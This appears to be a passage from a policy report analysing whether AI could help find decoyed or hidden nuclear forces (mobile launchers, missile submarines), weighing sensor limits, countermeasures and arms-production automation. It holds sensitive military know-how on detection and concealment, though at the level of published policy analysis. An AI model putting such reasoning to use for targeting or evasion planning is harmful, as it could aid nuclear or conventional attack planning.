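An attacker with only 100 missiles, each certain to destroy what it hits, would destroy about 10 launchers in the first case and about 53 in the second. To reach 90% precision, the software would have to reject almost 99% of the decoys. The hider can respond by building more decoys. If there were 9,000, the 90% filter would let 900 through, and precision would fall back to 10%.

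Whether the hider can afford enough decoys depends on their price. If the attacker fires one missile at every aim point, each decoy wastes one missile when the finder has no filter, but only a tenth of a missile on average when a filter rejects 90% of decoys. If a missile costs $2 million, each decoy then wastes an average of $200,000, or $20,000 if the filter rejects 99%. A hider that only wants to exhaust the enemy's missiles should pay no more than that per decoy. It may reasonably pay more if missiles are scarce, since decoys also save launchers.

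This is a better comparison than the one Geist and Blumenthal suggest when they write that deception could make multi-billion-dollar sensor systems useless. A satellite costs far more than a dummy, but it examines many thousands of objects over its life. The price of a dummy also rises with the number of sensors it has to fool. A wooden shape may pass in a photograph, but it also needs metal to pass on radar, heat to pass on infrared, and the ability to drive to survive days of observation. With enough of these features, a dummy would cost so much that it would make as much sense to buy another launcher.

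The calculation so far is too favorable to the finder because it assumes that the filter never rejects a real launcher. A hider can make real launchers look like dummies, much as Geist and Blumenthal suggest adding fake traces to genuine radio traffic. If the filter wrongly discards ten launchers, 90 of the remaining 180 aim points are real. Precision barely changes, from 53% to 50%, but an attacker who trusted the list would leave the ten discarded launchers untouched. A finder can accept this if it needs to destroy many targets, but not if it needs to destroy all of them.

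### Whether training images are too scarce

A model must learn what a real launcher looks like before it can reject decoys. Loss and Johnson doubted in 2019 that it could, because there are far fewer photographs of launchers than of trucks. If a training set had 9,990 trucks and ten launchers, a model that labeled everything a truck would be right 99.9% of the time, so training for accuracy alone may teach it to miss launchers. Adding artificial variations of the launcher pictures would help the model find more launchers, but it would then mistake trucks that resembled those variations for launchers. Loss and Johnson also argued that a picture shows a vehicle's shape but not its function, and that nobody can test such a system in the conditions of a real nuclear strike before relying on it.

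Kallenborn replied three weeks later that AI would not work alone. He argued that spies, satellites and drones could collect more training data, citing news reports of unexplained drones over the American naval base at Bangor, home to eight missile submarines. Analysts could check what the software found, and their knowledge of an enemy's habits could narrow the search. He conceded that outsiders cannot judge whether states have enough data, because states keep their collection secret. His reply is persuasive about the wider system, but it does not answer the technical problem with artificial images.

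That problem has partly eased. Developers can penalise a model more heavily for missing a launcher than for mislabelling a truck, though this causes more false alarms. Many newer models first learn general features from huge collections of unlabelled pictures, so they need fewer labelled examples of each object. This undercuts Loss and Johnson's claim that AI cannot learn rich concepts from a few cases. Artificial images have improved too. In 2019 Loss and Johnson had in mind existing pictures warped by hand. Developers can now generate a vehicle in three dimensions and show it from any angle, in any light and half-covered by a net.

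Generated images of a missile launcher are only as good as the developers' knowledge of it. A generator trained on parade photographs will produce launchers as they look on parade, but the enemy may have changed the chassis or hidden the missile inside a commercial trailer. In 2021, an Air Force model failed when the viewing angle changed, which shows how much such differences can matter. Telling launchers from decoys is harder still, because developers need examples of both and the enemy decides which ones they see. With newer methods, the number of launcher pictures matters less than whether they show launchers as the enemy will hide them. There is little public evidence of how well current models recognize launchers hidden in these ways.

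### Decoys in the field

*Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) recounts that coalition forces made about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles over 43 days in the 1991 Gulf War. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed around 20 more. The official American survey of the air war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single one. Most or all of what they hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on radar or infrared. Iraq achieved this even though the coalition controlled the air, but the coalition had only the sensors of 1991 and no machine learning.

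The numbers from NATO's 1999 air campaign in Kosovo are more contested. Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, cites a September 1999 assessment by NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, that NATO had struck 93 tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators had physical evidence for 26 of them, 14 tanks and 12 guns. The other 67 rested on what The Independent reported as "multiple sources". Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, described a leaked US Air Force report that found only 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 NATO had confirmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) answered that the leaked report was a working draft from one part of the investigation. Yugoslav General Pavkovic said his army had lost seven tanks.

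None of these figures counts the decoys that NATO hit. Decoys may explain some of the gap between claims and wreckage, but pilots can also miss, two crews can claim the same tank, and an army can tow away its wrecks before investigators arrive. The evidence that decoys worked is mostly anecdotal. In The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, a Yugoslav official claimed that troops fired their missiles and then put mock-ups where the batteries had stood. The trick depended on the delay while NATO identified the firing point and sent aircraft back. AI that shortened this delay would leave less time for the swap, so it could defeat this kind of deception without getting better at recognising fakes.

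Ryan and Singer reported in May 2025 that Russia was sending dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences and confuse the people who direct them. They also expect 3D printers to produce dummy equipment and large numbers of false radio emitters, which would make deception cheaper. The scale and persistence of the Russian effort suggest that Russia considers the decoys worth their price, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing how many interceptors the decoys absorb. Success against air defences also might not carry over to decoy launchers, because an air defence crew has minutes to decide whether an approaching drone is real, while an analyst studying a parked vehicle can sometimes wait for another image.

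## Whether AI could find hidden nuclear forces

Missile silos have lost much of their protection as warheads have become more accurate. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 International Security policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack therefore depends more on submarines and on mobile launchers, which Russia, China and North Korea use for long-range missiles.

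To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to know where all of these weapons were at the same time. A photograph of a launcher taken in the morning is of little use by the afternoon because the launcher may have moved.

### How quickly a target is lost

Suppose a sensor loses sight of a target that travels at speed v. After a time t, the target may be anywhere in a circle of radius vt, so the searcher has to cover an area of:

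π(vt)²

Ten minutes after it was last seen, a launcher driving at 60 km/h may be anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres. After an hour the area is 11,310 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the time. The search area is smaller if the launcher keeps to roads. On a single road without junctions, it must be on a 20-kilometre stretch after 10 minutes or a 120-kilometre stretch after an hour, though each junction adds another branch. A submarine at 5 knots, about 9 km/h, is far slower, but it isn't confined to roads and may stay lost for longer. After a day it may be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England.

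A launcher can also keep moving after an attacker has found it. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) puts the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. AI can cut image analysis from hours to seconds, but it does not shorten that flight. In half an hour, a launcher at 60 km/h could be anywhere within an area of 2,827 square kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen nuclear warheads to cover one launcher confined to a single road, and several dozen if the launcher could use other roads or drive across country. An attacker could instead send new coordinates to a missile in flight, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the signal.

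### Watching launchers from space

A mobile launcher is a large lorry, so many kinds of sensor can detect it. But it drives deep inside its own country, where foreign aircraft cannot patrol in peacetime and may not survive in war, so the search relies mainly on satellites. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their launchers in known garrisons and send them out only in a crisis. The search matters once the launchers have left, or if a nervous government keeps them on the road all the time.

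Fetter and Sankaran calculate that darkness and cloud let ordinary cameras see land only about 30% of the time. Using a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time.

Radar fills these gaps. Besides synthetic aperture radar, satellites can carry moving-target radar, which detects vehicles by how their motion shifts the frequency of the echo. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a much larger shift, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite detected cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h.

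The main obstacle has been the number of satellites needed. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined designs for a radar constellation that could track mobile launchers. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the most capable design had 21 satellites and would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given place at one-metre resolution only 20% to 40% of the time. On the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast vehicles 40% to 67% of the time. Raising image coverage to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, and each additional satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

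Radar satellites have become much cheaper since then. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, with a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres. Fetter and Sankaran expect that hundreds or thousands of such satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. However, each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites in the 2007 study would have covered. A hundred of them cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the price of surveying a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. A large constellation of small satellites also returns to the same place more often, images it from more angles, and keeps working if an enemy destroys a few.

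In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated different constellations of radar satellites, calculated how uncertain the searcher would be about each launcher's position, and worked out what an attack on a strong or a weaker adversary would require. He found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars. Defenders could defeat such systems with cheap or existing countermeasures. He concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to undermine the survival of mobile missiles.

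Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar constellation could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles. But he did not think their survival was guaranteed, because the American nuclear arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for not knowing exactly where the missiles are by attacking a wide area.

### Lieber and Press on North Korea

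*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming harder to hide. It uses maps of North Korea's roads to calculate how much of the network American sensors could see. Loss (2019), who examines this scenario, reports that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of the roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Adding eight drones, four outside North Korean airspace and four inside it, would give persistent coverage of about 97%.

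Fifty evenly spaced passes a day would be about 29 minutes apart, long enough for a launcher to travel 29 kilometres at 60 km/h. Persistent coverage therefore depends on the drones, and half of them would have to survive over North Korea. The 3% of roads left uncovered also matter more than their share suggests, because a crew that knows where they are can park on one.

Loss points out that Lieber and Press also assume the United States would recognise every launcher its sensors saw. This lets them treat geography separately from image analysis, but it means that 97% is the share of roads in view. The share of launchers found would probably be lower.

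North Korea is an unusually easy country to search. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik, 2017) notes that Lieber and Press say in a footnote that their result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and Russia about 140 times. The same satellites would pass over all three, but each can image only a limited area per pass, and a handful of drones would cover very little of Siberia. Lieber and Press have shown only that a small state with poor air defences can no longer rely on mobility alone.

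### Recognising a launcher

AI's clearest contribution is to sort the images. Fetter and Sankaran write that even if software mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio would require about a million other vehicles for each launcher.

Frequent looks make recognition easier, because the software has fewer vehicles to consider. Suppose a satellite lost a launcher 10 minutes ago and there are 1,000 other vehicles within reach of its last position. At the same error rate, the software would produce a false alarm in only one search out of ten. After an hour, the search area would be 36 times as large and might contain 36 times as many vehicles, so the software would produce three or four false alarms per search. If the satellites never lost sight of a launcher after it left its garrison, the software would only need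 to keep following it, without having to recognise it, which is why Pimpale strongly emphasises continuous coverage.

Vehicles are hard to follow when the defender is trying to hide them. A launcher can enter a tunnel or a crowded depot, and several similar lorries can then leave in different directions, so the searcher must follow them all or guess. Mountains also block radar, and a deep valley may be hidden from every angle available to the satellites. Pimpale suggests that a defender could cover remote roads with metal mesh to block radar and hang opaque cloth over it to block cameras. He thinks this could be done within months, whereas new satellites would take at least a year or two.

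A launcher can also be disguised. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet project of the 1980s to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked like a common lorry from outside and weighed about as much. The best satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. The ability to tell tanks from lorries would not help much against a launcher with the same wheels and outline as a lorry. Pimpale is confident that new American satellites will tell launchers from other traffic because an older radar aircraft had that ability.

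Radio signals can sometimes reveal what images do not, because several satellites can locate a transmitter by comparing the signals they receive. Crews can counter this with very short transmissions or buried cables. Fetter and Sankaran add that a defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

An attacker may not learn about some of these tricks until its software faces them in a war, because armies have good reason not to practise all of their countermeasures in peacetime, when satellites are watching. The American Patriot missile defence system had this kind of problem in 1991, when Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell and the unexpected debris confused its tracking software. Fetter and Sankaran write that the system needed eleven software modifications before it worked against the missiles. An attacker would have time for such repairs in a long conventional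 war, but not in a disarming nuclear attack, which has to work the first time.

Pimpale reasonably replies that tunnels, electric vehicles and closed roads are expensive, and that a defender who builds enough of them turns a cheap mobile force into something like a network of fixed shelters. The United States considered shelters for its MX missile in the 1980s and gave the idea up. If AI pushed Russia or China into such a scheme, it would weaken the advantage of mobility without finding any launchers. But their missiles might still survive, which matters more for deterrence than the cost does.

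### Iran's launchers in 2025 and 2026

The most serious recent test of hunting mobile missile launchers has been in Iran, whose launchers fire conventional missiles. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel's government said that its forces had destroyed more than half of them, but Iran kept firing missiles until the ceasefire. Iran could still strike back at the United States and Israel in the 2026 war. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* (2026) argues that Iran's continued ability to strike back will confirm North Korea's belief in buried facilities and dispersed missile forces.

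The unconfirmed claims from the 1991 Scud hunt showed that an attacker's count of destroyed launchers should be treated with caution. Sensors have improved so much since then that the Israeli claim may well be close to the truth. Loss cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Green that gives several reasons why 1991 is a poor guide to a modern search. Preparation has improved as well. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, fifteen American intelligence agencies and commands mapped the roads, hiding places and likely launch areas, but no Scuds appeared, so their work was not tested.

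Even if the Israeli figure is exactly right, destroying half of an enemy's launchers is a success only by the standard of conventional war, because it greatly reduces the number of missiles the enemy can fire each day. It would be a failure as nuclear counterforce, because the remaining launchers could have destroyed many cities if their missiles had been nuclear.

In most respects the attackers in Iran had an easier task than they would have against Russia or China. Iran is much smaller, and its air defences could not keep out Israeli and American aircraft. The attackers searched for days or weeks, and a launcher that fired a missile gave away its position. In a disarming attack, the attacker would have to find the launchers before any fired. Strong air defences would keep most drones out of Russia and China, which would leave the attacker more dependent on satellites.

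The campaigns against Iran are good evidence that modern sensors and AI do not guarantee finding every launcher, even in favourable conditions. They do not show how many launchers would survive an all-out nuclear attack, partly because the campaigns had many other objectives. A conventional bomb also has to land very close to a launcher to destroy it, but a nuclear weapon does not, so an attacker willing to use many warheads could succeed with poorer information.

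### Listening for submarines

Submarines present the opposite problem because there are few of them, but each can carry many warheads. Pimpale notes that most countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea in peacetime. The ocean hides them from most sensors, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres, about 30 times the area of China, while staying within range of targets in Russia.

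Sound travels further through water than light or radio waves do, so navies have mainly searched for submarines by listening. At certain depths, layers of warm and dense water trap sound and carry it for hundreds of miles. During the Cold War, the United States laid underwater microphones across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, through which Soviet submarines had to pass to reach the Atlantic. The microphones gave a submarine's rough position, which aircraft or other submarines then narrowed down. When longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay in defended waters near home, the Americans followed them there. Pimpale quotes the commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

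This history shows that submarines are not inherently invulnerable. But Ludvik observes that Lieber and Press rely on Cold War evidence for their argument about submarines because current capabilities are secret. Submarines have since become much quieter. In 2018 a retired senior American naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could find China's missile submarines with high certainty in a crisis, even though analysts generally consider them noisier than Russia's.

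AI can help detect submarines by sound. Software trained on many recordings can pick out a faint engine from the noise of waves, shrimp and merchant ships, and it can combine data from many microphones, which extends the range at which a given submarine can be heard. It cannot recover a sound so faint relative to the noise that the recording lacks enough information to identify it. Pimpale, who is otherwise optimistic about detection, expects submarines to keep their advantage if better signal processing is the only change.

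A searcher can also send out sound and listen for the echo, which works even against a completely silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of modern low-frequency sonar at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres, though the exact figures are secret. At 100 kilometres, one ship covers about 31,000 square kilometres. Covering the whole American patrol area would take more than 9,000 ships, or four times as many at 50 kilometres. Each ship's sonar would also reveal its position to the submarine, which could move away.

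### Magnetic fields, wakes and light

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect it from 10 times further away. Fetter and Sankaran write that conventional instruments can detect a well-protected submarine at a few hundred metres. Superconducting sensors that are 1,000 times more sensitive might manage a few kilometres, and the theoretical limit for quantum sensors is perhaps 10 kilometres. These ranges assume that software can remove the natural variations in the Earth's field, which are many orders of magnitude larger than the signal.

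Fetter and Sankaran then suppose that someone has built a reliable sensor with a range of 5 kilometres. Watching the entire American patrol area continuously would take millions of floating sensors. Scanning it once a day would take about 10,000 aerial drones that never landed, or 100,000 underwater drones. Daily scans would not track a submarine reliably, because at 5 knots it could move more than 200 kilometres in a day.

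The same calculation is less reassuring for Russia and China, which keep their missile submarines in defended waters close to home. Scanning one million square kilometres a day with this imagined sensor would take about 35 aerial drones or 350 underwater ones. Russian and Chinese submarines therefore depend less than American ones on the size of the ocean and more on the ships and aircraft that keep searchers away.

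Some writers expect radar satellites to find submarines by detecting the waves that submarines make on the surface. Pimpale considers this highly promising because progress depends mostly on signal processing and a better understanding of the sea. Fetter and Sankaran disagree. They write that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if it already knew where to point its radar, but that the radar's resolution is about ten times worse when it scans a wide area. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves. If they are right, a commander can avoid this kind of search by going deep and slowing down, even if the software improves.

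Laser light is more threatening because it can reveal a submarine that is hardly moving. A satellite sends down a pulse and times its return. Light that bounces off a hull comes back earlier than light that goes deeper. Pimpale writes that this can work to a depth of about 200 metres, which includes much of the range where submarines normally operate, and that China is trying to reach 500. Greater depths are harder to reach because water absorbs and scatters light. If every 25 metres of water halved the light, a pulse that went down 200 metres and back would return with about one part in 65,000. Another 100 metres of depth would weaken it by a factor of 256.

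Clouds and sea ice also block lasers. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for clear weather. That may work for one submarine, but the attacker needs to find all of them at once. If each had an independent 50% chance of being under clear sky, four would be visible together about 6% of the time and ten about 0.1% of the time. The attacker could also never be sure that it had found them all, because a submarine too deep to detect looks the same as empty water.

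Other signs seem even less useful at present. A submarine slightly disturbs gravity, but Fetter and Sankaran put the detection range at a few hundred metres at best. Its reactor emits neutrinos, particles that are hard to detect because they pass through almost anything. Pimpale hopes that new physics could make neutrino detectors far smaller, and points to a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kilograms, but he calls the idea speculative. Distance remains a serious obstacle, because a detector 200 kilometres from a reactor receives a hundred-millionth of the neutrinos it would receive at 20 metres.

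### Underwater drones

Since searching the open ocean is hard, an attacker might prefer to detect a submarine as it leaves port and follow it continuously. Navies have done this with crewed submarines, but they own few of them. Drones would be cheaper, and AI would let them navigate and react to the submarine's movements without a human operator. DARPA has tested a long-endurance drone called Manta Ray. Fetter and Sankaran think such vehicles could one day help to track missile submarines, but say their operational use remains unproven.

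AI can solve the problem of autonomy for drones that follow submarines, but mostly not the problem of energy. The power a vehicle needs underwater rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so following a submarine at 20 knots takes about 64 times as much power as following it at 5. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. Pimpale proposes small nuclear power sources and says they may take a year or more to develop, which seems optimistic for a reactor that has to be compact, quiet and safe enough to send unattended into foreign waters.

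A drone also has to report what it finds. Seawater absorbs most radio waves, so the drone must come near the surface, release a buoy or send sound through the water, any of which can reveal it. The submarine's navy can also check for followers by routing the submarine past friendly microphones and warships. The Soviet navy called this delousing. A government that found drones behind several of its missile submarines would probably see them as preparation for an attack and send more submarines to sea.

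Tracking would be easier at narrow passages. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a line of magnetic sensors could detect quiet submarines passing through the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Submarines can avoid such a line if they don't need to leave their home waters, and those that do need to leave can release decoys. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys per submarine would be feasible.

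### Whether a disarming attack could become feasible

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) accepts many of these limits and considers no single sensor decisive. But he predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering work behind military hardware and cut the hardware's cost by a factor of ten. He argues that a country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites, laser satellites, underwater drones and missile defences all at once. Each system would cover some of the others' gaps, and a rival could not respond quickly enough.

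Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence will probably hold. They argued that even very capable AI would not give an attacker the near certainty that a disarming attack requires, because rivals would adapt. Technical work by Fetter and Sankaran mostly supports this view. They conclude that technologically mature and determined states can offset the threat that machine learning poses to their nuclear forces.

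The two sides disagree about how many weapons an attacker can miss and still succeed. If the attacker must find everything, high success rates are not enough. Assuming the chances of finding each weapon are independent, an attacker with a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines will find all ten only about 60% of the time. With 100 launchers and a 99% chance of finding each, it will find them all only about 37% of the time. Pimpale answers that missile defence would stop the missiles that survived. His case therefore depends on a second technology working almost perfectly. If one missed submarine launched 100 warheads and the defence stopped 95, five would still arrive.

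Present defences are far from this. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success, and imagines replacing them with thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), a study of American plans for interceptors in space, estimates that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of them and would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The owner would have to keep replacing interceptors as they fell out of orbit. Lower costs would make it easier to build and replace them, but Stein and colleagues also find that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures, which cheaper interceptors would not prevent.

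Another disagreement is about timing. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into a disarming capability, and that the United States currently leads China by about seven months. If the lead stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before the United States had finished building, and could use it to design countermeasures. Pimpale expects leads to grow as AI speeds up AI research and governments keep their methods secret. That is possible, but his conclusion depends on it. A defender could also take some measures sooner than the attacker could build its sensors. By Pimpale's estimates, the defender could hide launchers under mesh within months, while the attacker would need two to four years to deploy sensors that find submarines. He is right that the defender could not redesign its fleet in time, since new submarines would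 take five to seven years. But it could change patrol routes, release decoys or keep more boats at sea sooner than that.

Pimpale's forecast of lower costs is also uncertain. He supports it with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which devote 28% to 48% of their spending to research and development and 21% to 22% to administration and sales. The remaining 31% to 51% goes to production and delivery. If AI made all research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that components would become cheaper too, because much of their price reflects design and testing. For example, a device for finding a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This makes large savings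 plausible for some components, but it does not show that whole systems would become ten times cheaper.

Even a tenfold fall in the price of interceptors might not be enough to reverse the economics of missile defence. To show how AI could do this, Pimpale imagines a nuclear missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor whose price falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the attacker could still add decoys that cost much less than either. The prices are illustrative, but they show how much his conclusion depends on the size of the saving.

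On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case about the United States, Russia and China. Their case is weaker for small arsenals. North Korea has few roads to watch and lacks the air defences of a great power, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* predicts that states like it will struggle to protect their weapons while the strongest states keep theirs secure. Ludvik points out that the survival of small arsenals has always been uncertain, yet no great power has launched a disarming attack on one. In past crises, conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography helped restrain the stronger side.

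## How weapons production is automated

Pimpale's case for a disarming attack relies on AI making satellites, drones and interceptors far cheaper to build, which depends largely on factories. Machines have cut and welded weapon parts for decades, but people still do much of the assembly, keep the machines running and decide what to do when a part doesn't fit.

### Four levels of automation

Manufacturers can automate at four levels. A single automated machine does one job, such as cutting a part from a digital drawing, while people load it, repair it and carry its output to the next machine. An unstaffed factory links such machines with conveyors and driverless carts, so production continues without workers on the floor. In an AI-coordinated factory, software decides which machine makes which part and when, and changes the plan after a new order or a breakdown. A self-building industry would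 also make the robots, machine tools and buildings for new factories, so it could expand without more workers.

Factories do not have to reach these levels in order. AI can schedule the work of human assemblers, and an unstaffed factory can run on fixed programs without AI.

Single automated machines are common in arms plants. Unstaffed factories exist too, but most make civilian goods, and companies use terms such as "dark factory" loosely. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chang'an car plant in Chongqing where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles turn out a car every 60 seconds. It says the plant could theoretically run in the dark without human labour, but does not say that it does. In VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi says that its phone factory has automated 100% of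 its key processes, but the figure depends on which processes count as key. *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives a more informative example. The appliance maker Gree cut the workforce on a 480-metre assembly line from more than 70 people to 20.

Evidence of AI-coordinated production also comes largely from companies describing their own plants. Xinhua reports that the electronics maker TCL runs more than 2,000 AI agents (programs that pursue a task with some independence) at an air-conditioner complex in Guangzhou. One unmanned line there finishes an air conditioner every seven seconds. TCL expected the complex to make about four million units in 2026, half its designed capacity. Many of the agents help with inspection, so their number is a poor guide to how much of the planning they do.

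The measured gains can be small. At the cement maker Conch, an AI model adjusts production in real time while workers watch. According to eWeek's *China Bets on AI and Robots to Protect Its Factory Edge*, the company says AI has cut coal use by 1% on one production line, which saves about $300,000 a year. Engineers have long tuned cement kilns, which may leave AI little to improve.

There is no good public evidence of an unstaffed weapons factory. Defence Security Asia's *China’s AI ‘Dark Factory’ Produces J-20 Stealth Fighters Almost Nonstop* claims that China has one, but the report is unconfirmed. No industry anywhere can build its own factories without people. TCL plans to model plants in Thailand and Pakistan on its Guangzhou factory, which saves design work, but people still have to build them and get the production lines working.

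### A small drone from design to testing

The small attack drones that Ukraine uses in the millions are simple products, which makes them a good example of what people and machines each do in production. Soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones because the pilot steers using a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera. Each drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and security.

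Engineers first decide what a drone must carry, how far it must fly and how it will cope with jamming. Language models can write much of the software. Other AI tools can propose shapes for parts or turn photographs into 3D models, as Defense One's *Could this breakthrough in robot manufacturing reshape warfare?* describes. People still set the requirements, fly the prototypes and hear from soldiers what went wrong.

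A weapon's design also determines how much work the factory must do to build it. Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, designs its products to be easy to make. It prefers aluminium to titanium and avoids castings and forgings where it can, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). These choices let more suppliers make the parts and reduce the need for specialised machinery.

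The next task is to get the parts to the factory in the right order. Anduril's Fury, a jet-powered combat drone much larger than an FPV drone, has about 5,000 entries on its parts list, though the company calls it simple. In ChinaTechNews' *China Now Has 1,260 5G Factories and AI Agents Running Assembly Lines* (2026), Xiao Zhe, a co-founder of Black Lake Technologies, said that AI agents now break down drawings, choose each part's route through the machines and revise the schedule as orders change. His company sells factory software, but the claim is plausible because computers have long been good at scheduling. People still negotiate with suppliers and judge whether a substitute motor is good enough.

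Automation works best for making parts. *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, describes a machining hall at ten at night with hardly anyone in sight, where driverless carts carried workpieces to more than ten large machine tools. Defense One notes that advanced 3D printers often still need people to prepare the design, choose the process or finish the part. Small-drone makers typically buy their motors, cameras and circuit boards, so they gain little from automating part production themselves.

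Assembly still takes a lot of labour. At the Ukrainian company Vyrii Industries, one person used to assemble four to six drones a day, according to Ivan Demydenko, a manager there (Volynskyi, 2026, *A drone made every three minutes*). Vyrii now divides the work among nine people, each doing one job, such as building frames or attaching motors. The line finishes a drone every three minutes. At that rate, an eight-hour shift would produce 160 drones, or about 18 per person, three to four times as many as before. The gain came from dividing up the work, a method car makers adopted more than a century ago. Gree's automation raised output per worker by a similar factor, if its line still runs at the old speed.

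Announcements can exaggerate how much of this work machines do. Tech.eu's *Quantum Systems and Frontline Robotics set up Europe’s first foreign drone production* (2025) reported that a German-Ukrainian venture, Quantum Frontline Industries, would open a "fully automated" production line. The venture began shipping drones in March 2026. When a reporter visited its warehouse near Munich for RFE/RL's *Everyone Wants Ukraine’s Drones*, workers were welding and assembling parts at metal tables. Most of the roughly 60 staff worked 10 to 12 hours a day, six days a week.

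Much more automation is possible for a product that sells in large numbers. DroneXL (2025) describes an earlier video of a largely automated line at DJI, the Chinese maker of consumer drones, where drones moved between stations on their own. DJI could spread the cost of that line over many nearly identical drones.

Sensors and AI can take over part of the inspection. TCL uses infrared sensors to find refrigerant leaks and special lighting for fine visual checks. At Vyrii, a person inspects every drone at the end of the line and returns faulty ones to the assembler with an explanation. The assembler learns from the error, and the company catches it on the first few drones, before it spoils a whole batch.

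Finally, the factory tests the drone. A computer can check whether its cameras, radios and motors respond. The workers near Munich used laptops to test cameras and guidance systems. People still have to interpret unexpected results. For example, a weak video signal may come from a bad antenna, a loose connector or interference in the building.

### Robots that learn factory tasks

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Defense One notes that they can't see when they are out of line or have made a mistake, so the factory has to present every part in exactly the right position. Wiring is especially difficult because a cable bends differently each time. Developers are therefore training robots to respond to camera images. In one method, a person demonstrates the task many times and the robot learns to copy it. In another, the robot practises, often in simulation,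 and the software learns from a score which attempts worked.

A TCL factory in Huizhou uses a robot with AI and three-dimensional vision to connect the signal and interface ports on television sets, a job that workers used to do by hand. *Inside China's factories, computing power is reshaping manufacturing* (闫, 2026) quotes a TCL engineer as saying that the system, introduced in 2025, had helped the company reach a pass rate of 99.8%, meaning the share of products that pass inspection. The robot's own success rate may be lower, because workers can correct its failures before the inspection. Without the earlier pass rate, we also can't tell from this figure how much the robot improved production.

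High success rates matter because errors accumulate. Suppose a drone takes 50 assembly operations, and a robot completes each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The share of drones that it assembles without any error is:

p⁵⁰

If assembling a drone takes 50 operations, a robot that succeeds at each one 95% of the time would assemble only about 8% of drones correctly, even though that success rate would look impressive in a demonstration. The share of drones assembled correctly rises to 61% at a 99% success rate and 90% at 99.8%. To assemble 99% of drones correctly, the robot could fail only about once in 5,000 operations.

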